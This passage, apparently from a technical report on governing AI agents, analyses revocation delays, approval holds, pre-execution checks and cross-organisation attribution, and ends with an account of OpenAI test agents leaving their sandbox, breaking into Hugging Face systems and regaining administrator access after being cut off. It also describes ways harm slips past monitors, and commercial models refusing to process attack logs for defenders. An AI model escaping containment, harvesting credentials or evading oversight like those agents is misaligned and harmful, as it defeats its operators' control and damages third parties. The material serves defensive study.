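*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) explicitly includes "robotic users". A message can identify a session by its number or by a combination of user, device and organisation, and it applies to every matching session. If the company's message named only Dana as the user, it could therefore end the sessions of all agents working under her name. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes uses of three events: a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in whether a device meets the company's rules. None is specific to one link in a delegation chain.

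Pushed signals can also make a missed message more serious when tokens last longer. Microsoft uses the signals in Entra, its identity service, and extends token lifetimes from one hour to as much as 28 hours for programs that support the signals. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a service misses the revocation message and has no other check, it could accept the token for the rest of the 28 hours.

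### How long providers say revocation takes

Microsoft, Google and AWS publish figures for how long access changes take to apply. Google Cloud's figures are in *Access change propagation*, and AWS's figure for policy changes is in *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: wait for a default token to expire | Up to 1 hour |
| Microsoft: pushed event, such as a disabled account | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
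| Microsoft: change an access policy or group membership | Up to 1 day; 2 hours for some policy changes |
| Google Cloud: change an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud: change a group's membership | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| AWS: change a permission policy | Possibly a few minutes |

These are the providers' own figures for their general access systems, and Microsoft's page is about user accounts. None measures how quickly an agent stopped, but they still show that the method of withdrawing access matters. Removing an agent from a group is a poor choice in an emergency. Google notes that removing a member generally takes longer to spread than adding one, and Microsoft recommends revoking a user's sessions when a policy or group change has to take effect immediately.

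Since the bank accepted Dana's payment within a second, revocation on these timescales could only have prevented later ones.

### Authority that has already moved downstream

Revoking Dana's original token may leave the payment agent's token working, because token exchange creates a new token with its own expiry time, and the bank may check only the new token. Under Lodderstedt's draft, a server that revokes a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, should also invalidate all access tokens from the same grant if it supports revoking them. But if the bank's own server issued the final token, the company's server cannot invalidate it directly.

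Work that a service has already accepted can continue after every token is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the process has exited, while a message from the task is still in a queue and a remote program can act on it. Under both MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol, a cancellation is a request and doesn't prove that the work has stopped. If the payment agent had scheduled the €4,800 transfer for the next day, revoking the agent's token would not cancel the transfer. The company would have to cancel the transfer order separately.

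One way to invalidate tokens further down the chain is to have each token refer to its parent, so that the final service can check the whole chain on every call. Withdrawing the orchestrator's token then invalidates the payment agent's token too. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, checking a chain of three tokens one after another adds 60 milliseconds to each call.

Heartbeats avoid these checks. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a sub-agent's credential works only while its parent keeps proving it is active. With a proof every 30 seconds, sub-agents would stop within roughly 30 seconds of losing their parent. A broken network connection would stop them too, even if the parent was fine.

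*Agent-ZTA* (2026) describes how a system can act before anyone has revoked a credential. If the orchestrator starts to look compromised, the system can temporarily restrict the payment agent, even though that agent's own credential is still valid. Dana's company could let the agent read invoices but hold its transfers while somebody investigates.

Withdrawal can also go too far, because several principals may share an agent. Suppose a travel orchestrator uses the same payment agent to reimburse employees. If Dana withdraws only the purchasing orchestrator's authority over the payment agent, reimbursements should continue. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose their authority as

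$$T(e,G) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

Here $G$ is the network of delegations, $e$ is the withdrawn link, and $\mathrm{reach}$ gives all agents connected to a recognised source of authority by an unbroken chain. An agent loses its authority only if every such chain used $e$. The payment agent still has a chain through the travel orchestrator, so it isn't in $T$.

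Software that stops everything below the withdrawn link would halt reimbursements too, while software that covers only one company's agents would miss sub-agents at another company. When Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of 25 test workflows, their method kept all 320 shared agents that still had authority from another source, whereas stopping everything below the link revoked them. Thirteen of the 25 workflows had agents with more than one source of authority, but this selection of workflows doesn't show how common that is in real companies. The method also doesn't deliver revocations any faster.

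If Dana and the travel manager withdraw their links at the same time, software that checks each request separately finds the other person's chain still in place each time and leaves the payment agent running. The software has to remove both links before working out who still has authority.

Zhu and Wang add that a shared agent must switch explicitly to its remaining authority. Otherwise it could finish a purchasing payment using its permission to reimburse employees. They also require each receiving service to set up a fence, a check that refuses actions under the old authority. In their small test, the service still accepted a scheduled action that arrived late in two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only withdrew authority centrally, but rejected it in two runs with a fence. If a service can't confirm it has stopped the old work, their system reports the result as "indeterminate".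 Dana's company likewise shouldn't assume a stop has worked because nothing happened for ten minutes.

### Holding an action for a person

An approval hold is useful when the company has a reason to doubt a payment but can't justify refusing it automatically. The payment has to wait at the gateway, and the approver needs to see what it would do. For Dana's payment, the request could read:

> Should supplier B be paid €4,800 to the account ending in 0417? **The account on file ends in 2295.** The new number came from an email received at 14:10. The bank may be unable to return the money. The gateway will refuse this payment if there is no answer by 14:22.

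An approval prompt that only asked "Allow payment agent to call transfer?" would give the user too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some reports having both problems. Some uninformative prompts, for example, showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

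The gateway should write the request from the actual call and the supplier file. If the payment agent writes it, an attacker who controls the agent can make the payment sound routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries and attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

South describes Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that sends an approval request to the approver's own device, so they don't have to be at a computer. The agent continues with other work in the meantime, so one pending request doesn't hold up every invoice. But an answer that arrives after an hour is still too late for a ten-minute hold.

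NIST warns that relying too heavily on approval requests causes consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The approval record then no longer shows that anyone considered the action. NIST compares consent fatigue to attacks that send a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this effect. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general relaxation of standards doesn't explain the change. Some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. The proposed changes stayed about the same size, but size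 is only a rough measure of difficulty. Reviews also came to take about 3.5 times as long, which would be a serious problem for payments.

People also approve harmful actions in short experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants asked to approve actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's task (40.3%). The analysis was exploratory, and participants risked less by approving an action in a study than people do by sending their own money to a stranger.

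Asking reviewers more often can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of reviewers who tire. Suppose four of Dana's 400 daily invoices are fraudulent. A tired reviewer who sees all 400 and catches 40% of the frauds will stop 1.6 a day on average. If the gateway sends only the 20 with changed accounts, including three of the frauds, an alert reviewer who catches 90% will stop 2.7. Choosing which 20 to send is hard, though. In the paper's own test, reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky.

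NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. This would reduce interruptions, but users may write poor rules. Among the first 94 participants in the permission study, those who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. For payments, the company should probably write the rules centrally and ask a person only about exceptions, such as a changed account.

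A company can test whether its approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how quickly reviewers answer and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals and blocking the resulting actions before they take effect. If a reviewer approves all ten planted payments, the agent is effectively working without supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks and keeping approval away from people who benefit from the result. Dana may be a poor choice of approver if her bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly.

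### Correcting a completed write

When a stop comes too late, the company may still be able to compensate, which means taking a new action that counteracts the first. The stock agent's write at 14:02 is a fairly easy case, provided that the database keeps earlier versions:

1. The company stops the forecasting agent from sending more figures.
2. Staff find the version before the write, say version 17 with a reorder quantity of 100. The agent's write created version 18 with 1,000.
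3. The database restores 100 only if version 18 is still the latest. It makes the check and the change in one operation, so that nobody can alter the record in between.
4. Staff look for anything that used the figure of 1,000, such as an order to the supplier, and cancel it separately.
5. The log records the correction as a new action with its own authority and keeps the original entry.

The third step matters if a manager has changed the quantity to 150 at 14:20. Restoring version 17 would erase that change, so a person has to choose between 100 and 150. Restoring the whole database to 14:01 would be worse, because it would undo every sale since then.

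Some effects can only be partly corrected. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. Cancelling an order may incur a fee, and recalling a payment may require the recipient's agreement. Zhu and Wang therefore treat compensation as separate from stopping. Their system can certify that old authority will cause no further effects, but this certification doesn't cover whether anyone has repaired the earlier ones.

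The company should not normally ask the faulty agent to fix its own mistakes, since that would mean restoring the access the company has just withdrawn. A person or a separate program with narrow permission can make the correction.

### Stopping too much or waiting too long

The company should intervene if

$$pH > C$$

where $H$ is the loss it might prevent, $p$ the probability that the intervention prevents it, and $C$ the cost of the intervention, including any legitimate work it interrupts. The costs below are invented.

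| Intervention | Cost $C$ | Possible loss $H$ | Worthwhile if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the €4,800 payment for a day | €20 | €4,800 | 0.4% |
| End the session of copy 4 | €200 | €4,800 | 4.2% |
| Halt all purchasing for a day | €10,000 | €4,800 | Never worthwhile |
| Halt all purchasing for a day, with six altered invoices waiting | €10,000 | €28,800 | 35% |

Even a very weak suspicion justifies holding one payment. Halting all purchasing makes sense only if more bad payments are likely and the company cannot identify them.

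The probability $p$ depends on choosing the right agent and stopping it in time. If the company chose the right agent 72.3% of the time, the accuracy of the best methods on Who&When, and stopped it in time in half of those cases, $p$ would be about 36%. Stopping the wrong agent interrupts the company's useful work while the faulty agent carries on.

Waiting for better evidence raises the chance of choosing correctly but uses up the time in which a stop can still help. Holding the suspicious payment avoids much of this problem, because the money stays where it is while the company investigates. The company should therefore hold the payment first, then decide whether to end a session or withdraw a whole branch of authority.

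Even a brief stop can cause new errors. If copy 4 sends a transfer and loses its session before reporting it, the orchestrator may give the same invoice to another copy, so the company has to check with the bank before restarting the task. A mistaken stop may also take a while to undo. When an administrator disables a Microsoft account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

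## Calculating whether attribution will come in time

To stop an action, a company has to notice the problem, trace it, decide what to do and make the stop take effect, all before the deadline. In symbols:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{effect}} \le W$$

The left side is the total delay, $D$, and $W$ is the time from the action to its deadline. A company can measure each term with test actions.

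| Term | What it covers | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| $t_{\text{detect}}$ | From the action to the first alert that a person or program acts on | Plant payments with known faults and note when each alert arrives |
| $t_{\text{attribute}}$ | From the alert until the company knows enough for the stop it has in mind | Time the investigators in a drill |
| $t_{\text{decide}}$ | From that point to the instruction to stop | Compare times in the approval log |
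| $t_{\text{effect}}$ | From the instruction until services accept no more of the agent's actions | Revoke a test agent's access while it sends a harmless call every second, and note the last one that gets through |
| $W$ | From the action to its deadline | Ask the bank or supplier, then try to cancel test transactions after longer and longer intervals |

Audit detection latency covers only part of $t_{\text{detect}}$, because it leaves out the wait until somebody reads the log. How long attribution takes depends on the planned intervention, since holding one payment requires knowing much less than withdrawing the right branch of authority.

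A hold splits the calculation into two parts. The gateway has to place the hold before the original deadline, and the investigation has to finish before the hold ends. Placing the hold can be automatic and take milliseconds, which leaves people the whole length of the hold to investigate.

### How much happens in the meantime

Until the stop takes effect, the agents carry on working. If agent $i$ performs $r_i$ actions per unit of time and the total delay for that agent is $D_i$, the number of further actions is

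$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i D_i$$

Dana's company uses twenty copies of the payment agent to pay 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour. If stopping all the copies takes 30 minutes, they make 25 more payments in that time. If 1% of invoices are fraudulent, most likely none of those 25 is. But if a faulty update makes the invoice agent misread every account number, all 25 payments go to the wrong accounts, and at €4,800 each the company loses €120,000.

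The delay can differ between copies. Suppose 18 copies stop after ten minutes, but two miss the revocation message and keep working for an hour. On average, the 18 together make 7.5 further payments and the two together make 5, so a tenth of the copies cause 40% of the exposure.

A company can also reduce exposure by slowing the agents down. The unknown agent that cancelled 40 orders a minute at supplier B would cancel 400 in ten minutes. With a limit of five cancellations a minute, it would cancel only 50 in the same ten minutes. The formula assumes a steady rate, so it gives too low a figure if the agent starts new sub-agents or leaves queued work that continues after the stop.

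### Why averages mislead

Suppose staff handle 90 out of 100 alerts in four minutes and the other ten in an hour. They miss a ten-minute deadline in ten cases, even though the average is 9.6 minutes. The company should therefore look at the 95th and 99th percentiles, the times within which 95% and 99% of cases finish. An attacker can also choose a time when staff will be slow to respond, for example by sending the altered invoice just before a public holiday.

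Slow cases are more common when a task has many steps. If each tool call has a 1% chance of being slower than the 99th percentile, and an invoice needs 12 calls, about 11% of invoices will include at least one such call.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) reports how long software took to check each request against a list of access rules. With 5,000 rules, the median check took 17.2 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile was 108.2 milliseconds. If Dana's gateway had the same delays and timed out after 100 milliseconds, at least 5% of checks would fail, or at least 240 of her agents' 4,800 daily calls. The test measured only 100 requests at each list size, so the 95th percentile depends on a few slow requests.

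Adding up the 95th percentiles of the four steps does not normally give the 95th percentile of the total, because few cases are slow at every step. But some delays occur together, as when one network failure delays both the alert and the revocation. Timing whole cases from start to finish is safer.

### The €4,800 payment checked three ways

Suppose the bank sends the €4,800 as an instant transfer. The deadline is then when the bank receives the order, one second after the gateway logged the call at 14:12:07. The delays below are invented.

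| | Checked before execution | Held for 30 minutes | Found in a daily review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 ms: the account differs from the supplier file | 5 min: a scan of waiting payments finds the new account | 18 h 58 min: a reviewer notices it at 09:10 the next day |
| Attribute | 20 ms: the record shows the agent, Dana's grant and the email | 10 s: software traces the number to the email | 20 min: the reviewer searches the logs |
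| Decide | 5 ms: a rule refuses the payment | 12 min: a buyer calls supplier B | 5 min: the finance director agrees to a recall |
| Take effect | 5 ms: the gateway drops the order | 1 s: the gateway drops the order | 10 min: the bank takes the request |
| Total delay | 40 ms | 17 min 11 s | 19 h 33 min |
| Time to deadline | 2 s, after which the gateway refuses the call | 30 min, when the hold ends | 1 s, when the bank receives the order |
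| Result | Stopped | Stopped with 12 min 49 s to spare | Too late |

A faster tracing tool would not help the daily review, because detection alone would exceed the deadline by almost 19 hours. By the time of detection, the agents would have paid about 178 more invoices, 140 before the first day ended at 17:00 and 38 the next morning. With an ordinary transfer, the review might just succeed if the bank agreed to stop the payment.

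Whether the hold is long enough depends mainly on the phone call. If the buyer is at lunch and needs 40 minutes, the total rises to over 45 minutes and the hold runs out first. If the gateway then releases the payment at 14:42, the money is gone, but if it refuses, a genuine supplier merely gets paid later. Holding every payment for 30 minutes would leave about 25 waiting at any time, which hardly matters for invoices that are due in weeks.

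A hold also puts time between the check and the payment. The payment agent's grant was valid until 14:30, so a payment checked at 14:12 and sent at 14:42 would no longer have authority. The gateway has to repeat its checks on release, and Dana has to issue grants that outlast the hold.

### A database write and an email

At 14:02, the stock agent changed a reorder quantity from 100 boxes to 1,000. If the company sends its reorders at 18:00, staff have 3 hours and 58 minutes to correct the figure. In another invented case, an agent emails supplier A's confidential prices to supplier B, and the message leaves the company's mail server within a second. The table applies the delays from the payment example to all three actions.

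| Action | Time to deadline | Check before execution (40 ms) | 30-minute hold (about 17 min) | Review the next morning (done by 09:45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant transfer of €4,800 | 1 s | In time | In time | Too late |
| Stock write | 3 h 58 min | In time | In time, but other agents see the old figure for longer | 15 h 45 min too late |
| Email with confidential prices | 1 s | In time | In time, but every ordinary email is half an hour late | Too late |

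If the company moved the review from 09:00 to 16:00 and it still took 45 minutes, staff would correct the stock quantity by 16:45, over an hour before the reorder. Moving the review would not help with the email, because supplier B may have read the prices by 14:30, and the company could then use a review only to find out whom to warn.

Half an hour is too long to hold most emails, but the company could hold only external emails that contain prices. A check that finishes in time is useful only if it recognises the problem. A check that compares the recipient with the approved supplier list would pass this email, since supplier B is on the list.

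### What a check before execution costs

Nian and colleagues report the fullest published figures, which are for Aegis, a program that examines each tool call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from a call's details, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person decides.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Added delay, median | 8.3 ms |
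| Added delay, 95th percentile | 14.7 ms |
| Added delay, 99th percentile | 23.1 ms |
| Curated attacks blocked before they had any effect | 48 of 48 |
| False positives on 500 harmless calls | 1.2%, or 6 calls |

The delays come from 1,000 consecutive calls and include the web request to Aegis, but not the time a person takes to handle a pending call. For an invoice with 12 tool calls, the median delays add up to a tenth of a second.

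The false positives are a bigger burden. At 10,000 harmless calls a day, a rate of 1.2% means 120 false alarms. If each takes three minutes to review, that is six hours of work a day. If the same traffic included ten attacks and Aegis caught them all, only one alarm in 13 would be real, which could cause consent fatigue. The 1.2% rate comes from only six errors in 500 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. If the company's calls resemble the ones in the test, it should expect between 50 and 260 false alarms a day.

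Blocking all 48 attacks is encouraging, but the attacks were selected, so the result does not give a detection rate for attacks in general. Aegis also comes from the same research group, and Nian and colleagues call for independent replication. The altered invoice would probably have passed without a rule on account numbers.

Aegis also captures only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full delegation chain. That is enough to hold one payment or end one session, but not to choose which branch of delegated authority to withdraw.

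### Other measurements

In most other measurements, the software also adds little delay, although they cover different parts of the work. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) compares a check on a remote server with one on the agent's own machine. *AgentWall* (2026) tests a rule-based filter for agents on a user's computer. In *aiAuthZ*, each decision includes two encrypted database writes.

| Check | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | What the figures leave out |
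|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga's gateway | 0.05 ms | – | 0.24 ms | Model and network |
| *aiAuthZ* | 0.006 to 0.030 ms (range) | – | – | Everything outside the gateway |
| *AgentWall* | 0.198 ms (average) | 0.745 ms | – | Running the tool |
| *Before the Tool Call*, remote | 53–54 ms | 62–63 ms | 71–77 ms | The network trip to the server |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local | 174 ms | 243 ms | 358 ms | Running the tool |

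The local check in *Before the Tool Call* was slower than the remote one because it had to start a separate Python program. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends placing checks beside the agent to avoid a network call. This helps only if the local software is already running. The check should also run outside the agent's process, because a compromised agent could interfere with a check inside it.

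Some of the percentiles mean very little because the samples were so small. *AgentWall* had so few test cases that its 95th percentile equals its maximum. *AIP* (2026) reports that its delegation checks took less than 0.13% of the total time even at the 99th percentile, but with ten runs the 99th percentile is practically the slowest run.

Checks on whole delegation chains are still fast. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) simulated a medical reimbursement that passes from a patient's agent to a hospital's and then to an insurer's. The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time, and rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. The software accepted the other attack, which added a permission to one link in the chain, because it compared only the agents' names and order.

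In a separate test, the hospital's agent had the secret key that protected the authorisation. It raised the maximum payment from the €120 that the patient's side had authorised to €9,000, and every check passed. The insurer's agent would have known within milliseconds who sent the request, but it would still have paid up to the higher amount. Donno and colleagues conclude that agents need evidence that only the original source of the authority can produce.

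*CAPMAS* (2026) measured the delay from token exchange in simulated chains of one to 25 hops, with 20 milliseconds per network trip. Token exchange took about twice as long as using tokens whose permissions agents can narrow themselves. In the working prototype, which used the faster tokens, a full request took 10.8 seconds on average, including about ten seconds for the language model.

Heavy traffic can be a bigger problem than the delay of a single call. *CATP* writes each audit record to permanent storage before an action runs, and sustained about 4.3 calls per second in its tests. At that rate, Dana's 4,800 calls would take 19 minutes, which fits easily into a working day. But if twenty agents each made one call per second, the queue would grow by almost 16 calls every second. After one minute, a new call would wait more than three and a half minutes.

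A check's speed also doesn't indicate how much it catches. *Governed MCP* (2026) includes a text filter that runs in 7.5 microseconds, about a thousand times faster than Aegis, but it catches only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. The filter removes easy cases before a slower check runs.

### Choosing between before and after

Under this condition, if slow investigations, say at the 99th percentile of $D$, would miss the deadline, the company should attribute the action before it runs or hold it until someone has attributed it. If they would meet the deadline and staff can easily undo the effect, the company can let the action run and investigate afterwards.

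False alarms are the main argument against checking everything first. Suppose the company makes 400 payments and 2,000 stock writes a day, and a check wrongly flags 1.2% of each.

| | Payments | Stock writes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 4.8 | 24 |
| Review time at 3 minutes each | 14 min | 72 min |
| Cost of one missed error | €4,800, probably for good | 5 minutes to restore the figure, if staff find it by 18:00 |

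Protecting payments is worth fourteen minutes a day, but avoiding an occasional five-minute correction is not worth 72. However, the write can be reversed only until the reorder goes out, so the company should check the reorder before sending it. The agents can then change stock figures freely, and the gateway examines only the action that cannot be undone.

Where a simple rule is not enough, a company can combine a fast check with a slow one. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that draws up a plan once per task, using only the trusted objective and the list of tools. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. If the code flags 2% of calls and the model needs five seconds for each, the model adds an average of 0.1 seconds per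 call. A flagged payment still waits the full five seconds, but the wait does no harm while the money is still in the company's account.

Agent-Sentry has a similar design and uses its language model only for ambiguous cases. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. If each of Dana's 400 invoices is one run, it would wrongly stop 4.9% of them, or about 20 a day. Aegis's 1.2% is measured per call, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

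An investigation can also reach the wrong answer when there is enough time for it. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models tried to find the decisive mistake in 126 finished runs. GPT-5.5, the best of the eleven ranked models, found it in 45.2% of runs. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. An afternoon review can therefore restore the stock figure in time but blame the wrong agent, which would leave the fault in place for the next day.

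### When no single call looks harmful

One objection to all checks before execution is that the harm from a series of seemingly harmless calls may become apparent only at the end. For example, an agent might read a confidential document, copy part of it into an ordinary file and later send the file to a colleague who should not see it, even though reading, copying and sending are all normal office work.

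However, the gateway only has to detect the plan before the last irreversible step, and by then it can have a record of the earlier steps. In Muruaga's tests, a rule that compared pairs of actions missed this three-step leak, but a rule covering the whole sequence blocked the final message.

The gateway does not need to reread the full history each time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a short running summary of each task that records, for example, the most sensitive data the agent has handled, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps so far. A company can also remove some dangerous combinations of tools before a task begins. For example, an agent that has access to salary files but no way to send messages cannot leak the files by email. *ToolGuardian* (2026) vets tools before agents may use them, and its rules cover what tools can do together.

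These defences catch only the sequences somebody has thought of, as Muruaga's test with an incomplete list showed. When agents run in parallel, the gateway may also check two halves of a forbidden combination at the same instant and approve both. To prevent this, it has to decide such calls one at a time, which slows down busy systems.

There is also little evidence on how well these rules work. *AgentTrust* (2026) checks for seven kinds of multi-step attack, but its tests evaluate each action separately, so they cannot measure how much checking for sequences helps.

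CatchBench, by Zhao and colleagues, provides some evidence on how early monitors can detect trouble, although it concerns failed tasks rather than deliberate harm. Its monitors gave each run a risk score. CatchBench measured their accuracy as the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On coding tasks, one monitor reached 0.742 after a quarter of the run. In simulated customer service, none reached 0.70 at any point, and the best accuracy on finished runs was 0.665. For those tasks, waiting until the end would have added delay without making the failures much easier to recognise. CatchBench also measured progress as a share of the run's final length, which isn't known while the run is under way.

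The objection is most convincing when the harm consists of many small amounts. If a faulty agent overpays each of 400 daily invoices by €20, no single payment looks suspicious or completes a forbidden sequence. Only comparing total payments with total orders would reveal the overpayments, and every payment in the total would already be final. A company that compares the totals at the end of each day loses €8,000 before it can stop the agent, and if it compares them only once a week, it can lose €40,000 over five working days.

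## Attribution between organisations: what the incidents of 2026 show

Dana's company can compare its payments with its orders because it has both sets of records. But when an agent damages another organisation's systems, each side usually has only part of the evidence. The victim can log what the agent did on its systems, but not who gave the agent its task. The operator, which knows the task, may not know that the agent did anything outside its own systems. In July 2026, two companies did not discover that they were investigating the same agents until a week after the attack had ended.

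### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left their test environment and searched Hugging Face for anything that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for the rest.

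*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the victim's forensic account, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions. The table lists, in order, the first and last of these actions and what the two companies did afterwards.

| July 2026 (UTC where a time is given) | Event | Time since the first recovered action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action | – |
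| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 2 days 14 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face has cut access | 4 days 12 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing the operator | 7 days |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | 8 days |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about its own systems | 10 days |
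| 20 July | The two companies link their investigations | 11 days |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the customer enquiry under 16 July. That timeline comes from a conference talk, and OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July.

The first recovered action was not yet an attack on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), a replay of the incident, shows the agents at that point on an outside machine, which they went on to use as a base. It also gives the exact total, 17,613 actions. Over the 107 hours and 46 minutes between the first and last actions, the average rate was

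$$\frac{17{,}613}{107.77\ \text{hours}} \approx 163\ \text{per hour}$$

or one action every 22 seconds. The average hides large differences between days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 1,135 actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July, which is one every 76 seconds and one every 11 seconds. An analyst who took five minutes to examine one action on 11 July would have had about 27 new ones waiting at the end. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, so the rate says more about the defenders' workload than about the damage.

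On 12 July the count fell by half, to 3,892, but Hugging Face probably had little to do with the drop. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' side of the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but could not establish which.

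### Containment without a name

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. It closed the weaknesses they had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also contacted Modal, the cloud company that hosted the outside machine, to get the agents locked out there. Similarly, supplier B could end an unknown agent's session before finding out who had sent it.

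When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already removed the attacker from its systems and informed the police, but it still did not know which language model the agents used. It considered a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents used two models, an unreleased prototype and a model whose safeguards OpenAI itself had reduced for the test.

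Containment came before attribution but was still slow compared with the agents. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands in one part of a server system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. About 46 hours passed between their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the last recovered action. The attack escalated on a Saturday afternoon, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests that the weekend delayed its response, although the disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert.

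Hugging Face used AI to analyse its logs and says that this took hours instead of days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried would not process real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. Any company that plans to trace agents this way should check before an incident that its chosen model will process such logs.

### What connected the two investigations

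OpenAI found the link by chance. The alert of 19 July concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which, according to its report, had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. While following up the alert, investigators found an account where the agents had been keeping files, at an outside storage service that the report calls Organization 1.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Three things then matched:

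- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the intrusion.
- **A hostname.** The name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An outside account.** The same account at Organization 1 had turned up there too.

The matching credentials are the weakest evidence of the three. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials openly on the internet, where a second, unrelated attacker could also have found them. OpenAI's report therefore treats this match as a sign of a possible common incident. The hostname is better evidence because it points to a particular company, but an intruder could have broken into OpenAI's server and attacked from there. The account is probably the best evidence, because the agents used it for storage from 9 to 13 July and each company found it separately. It would be hard to explain all three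 matches without a common source.

OpenAI wrote to ask about its data on 17 July. If Hugging Face had replied with a list of the hostnames and accounts in its evidence, OpenAI might have recognised its own server then, three days earlier than it did. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the hostname by that point. A victim also has reasons to keep such a list private, since publishing it can warn the attacker or cast suspicion on an innocent company. Sending it in confidence to another company's security team avoids most of that risk.

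An even earlier clue came on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face blocked some agents that day, taking them for bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so requests from its servers were not unusual. The agents later worked through the outside machine. An investigator who traced that traffic to its apparent source would have reached a Modal customer, another victim of the same agents.

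### Six more days at the source

Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials, but not OpenAI's. After it shut the agents out on 13 July, activity inside OpenAI continued for another six days. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure. In a separate run the same day, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to an internal server.

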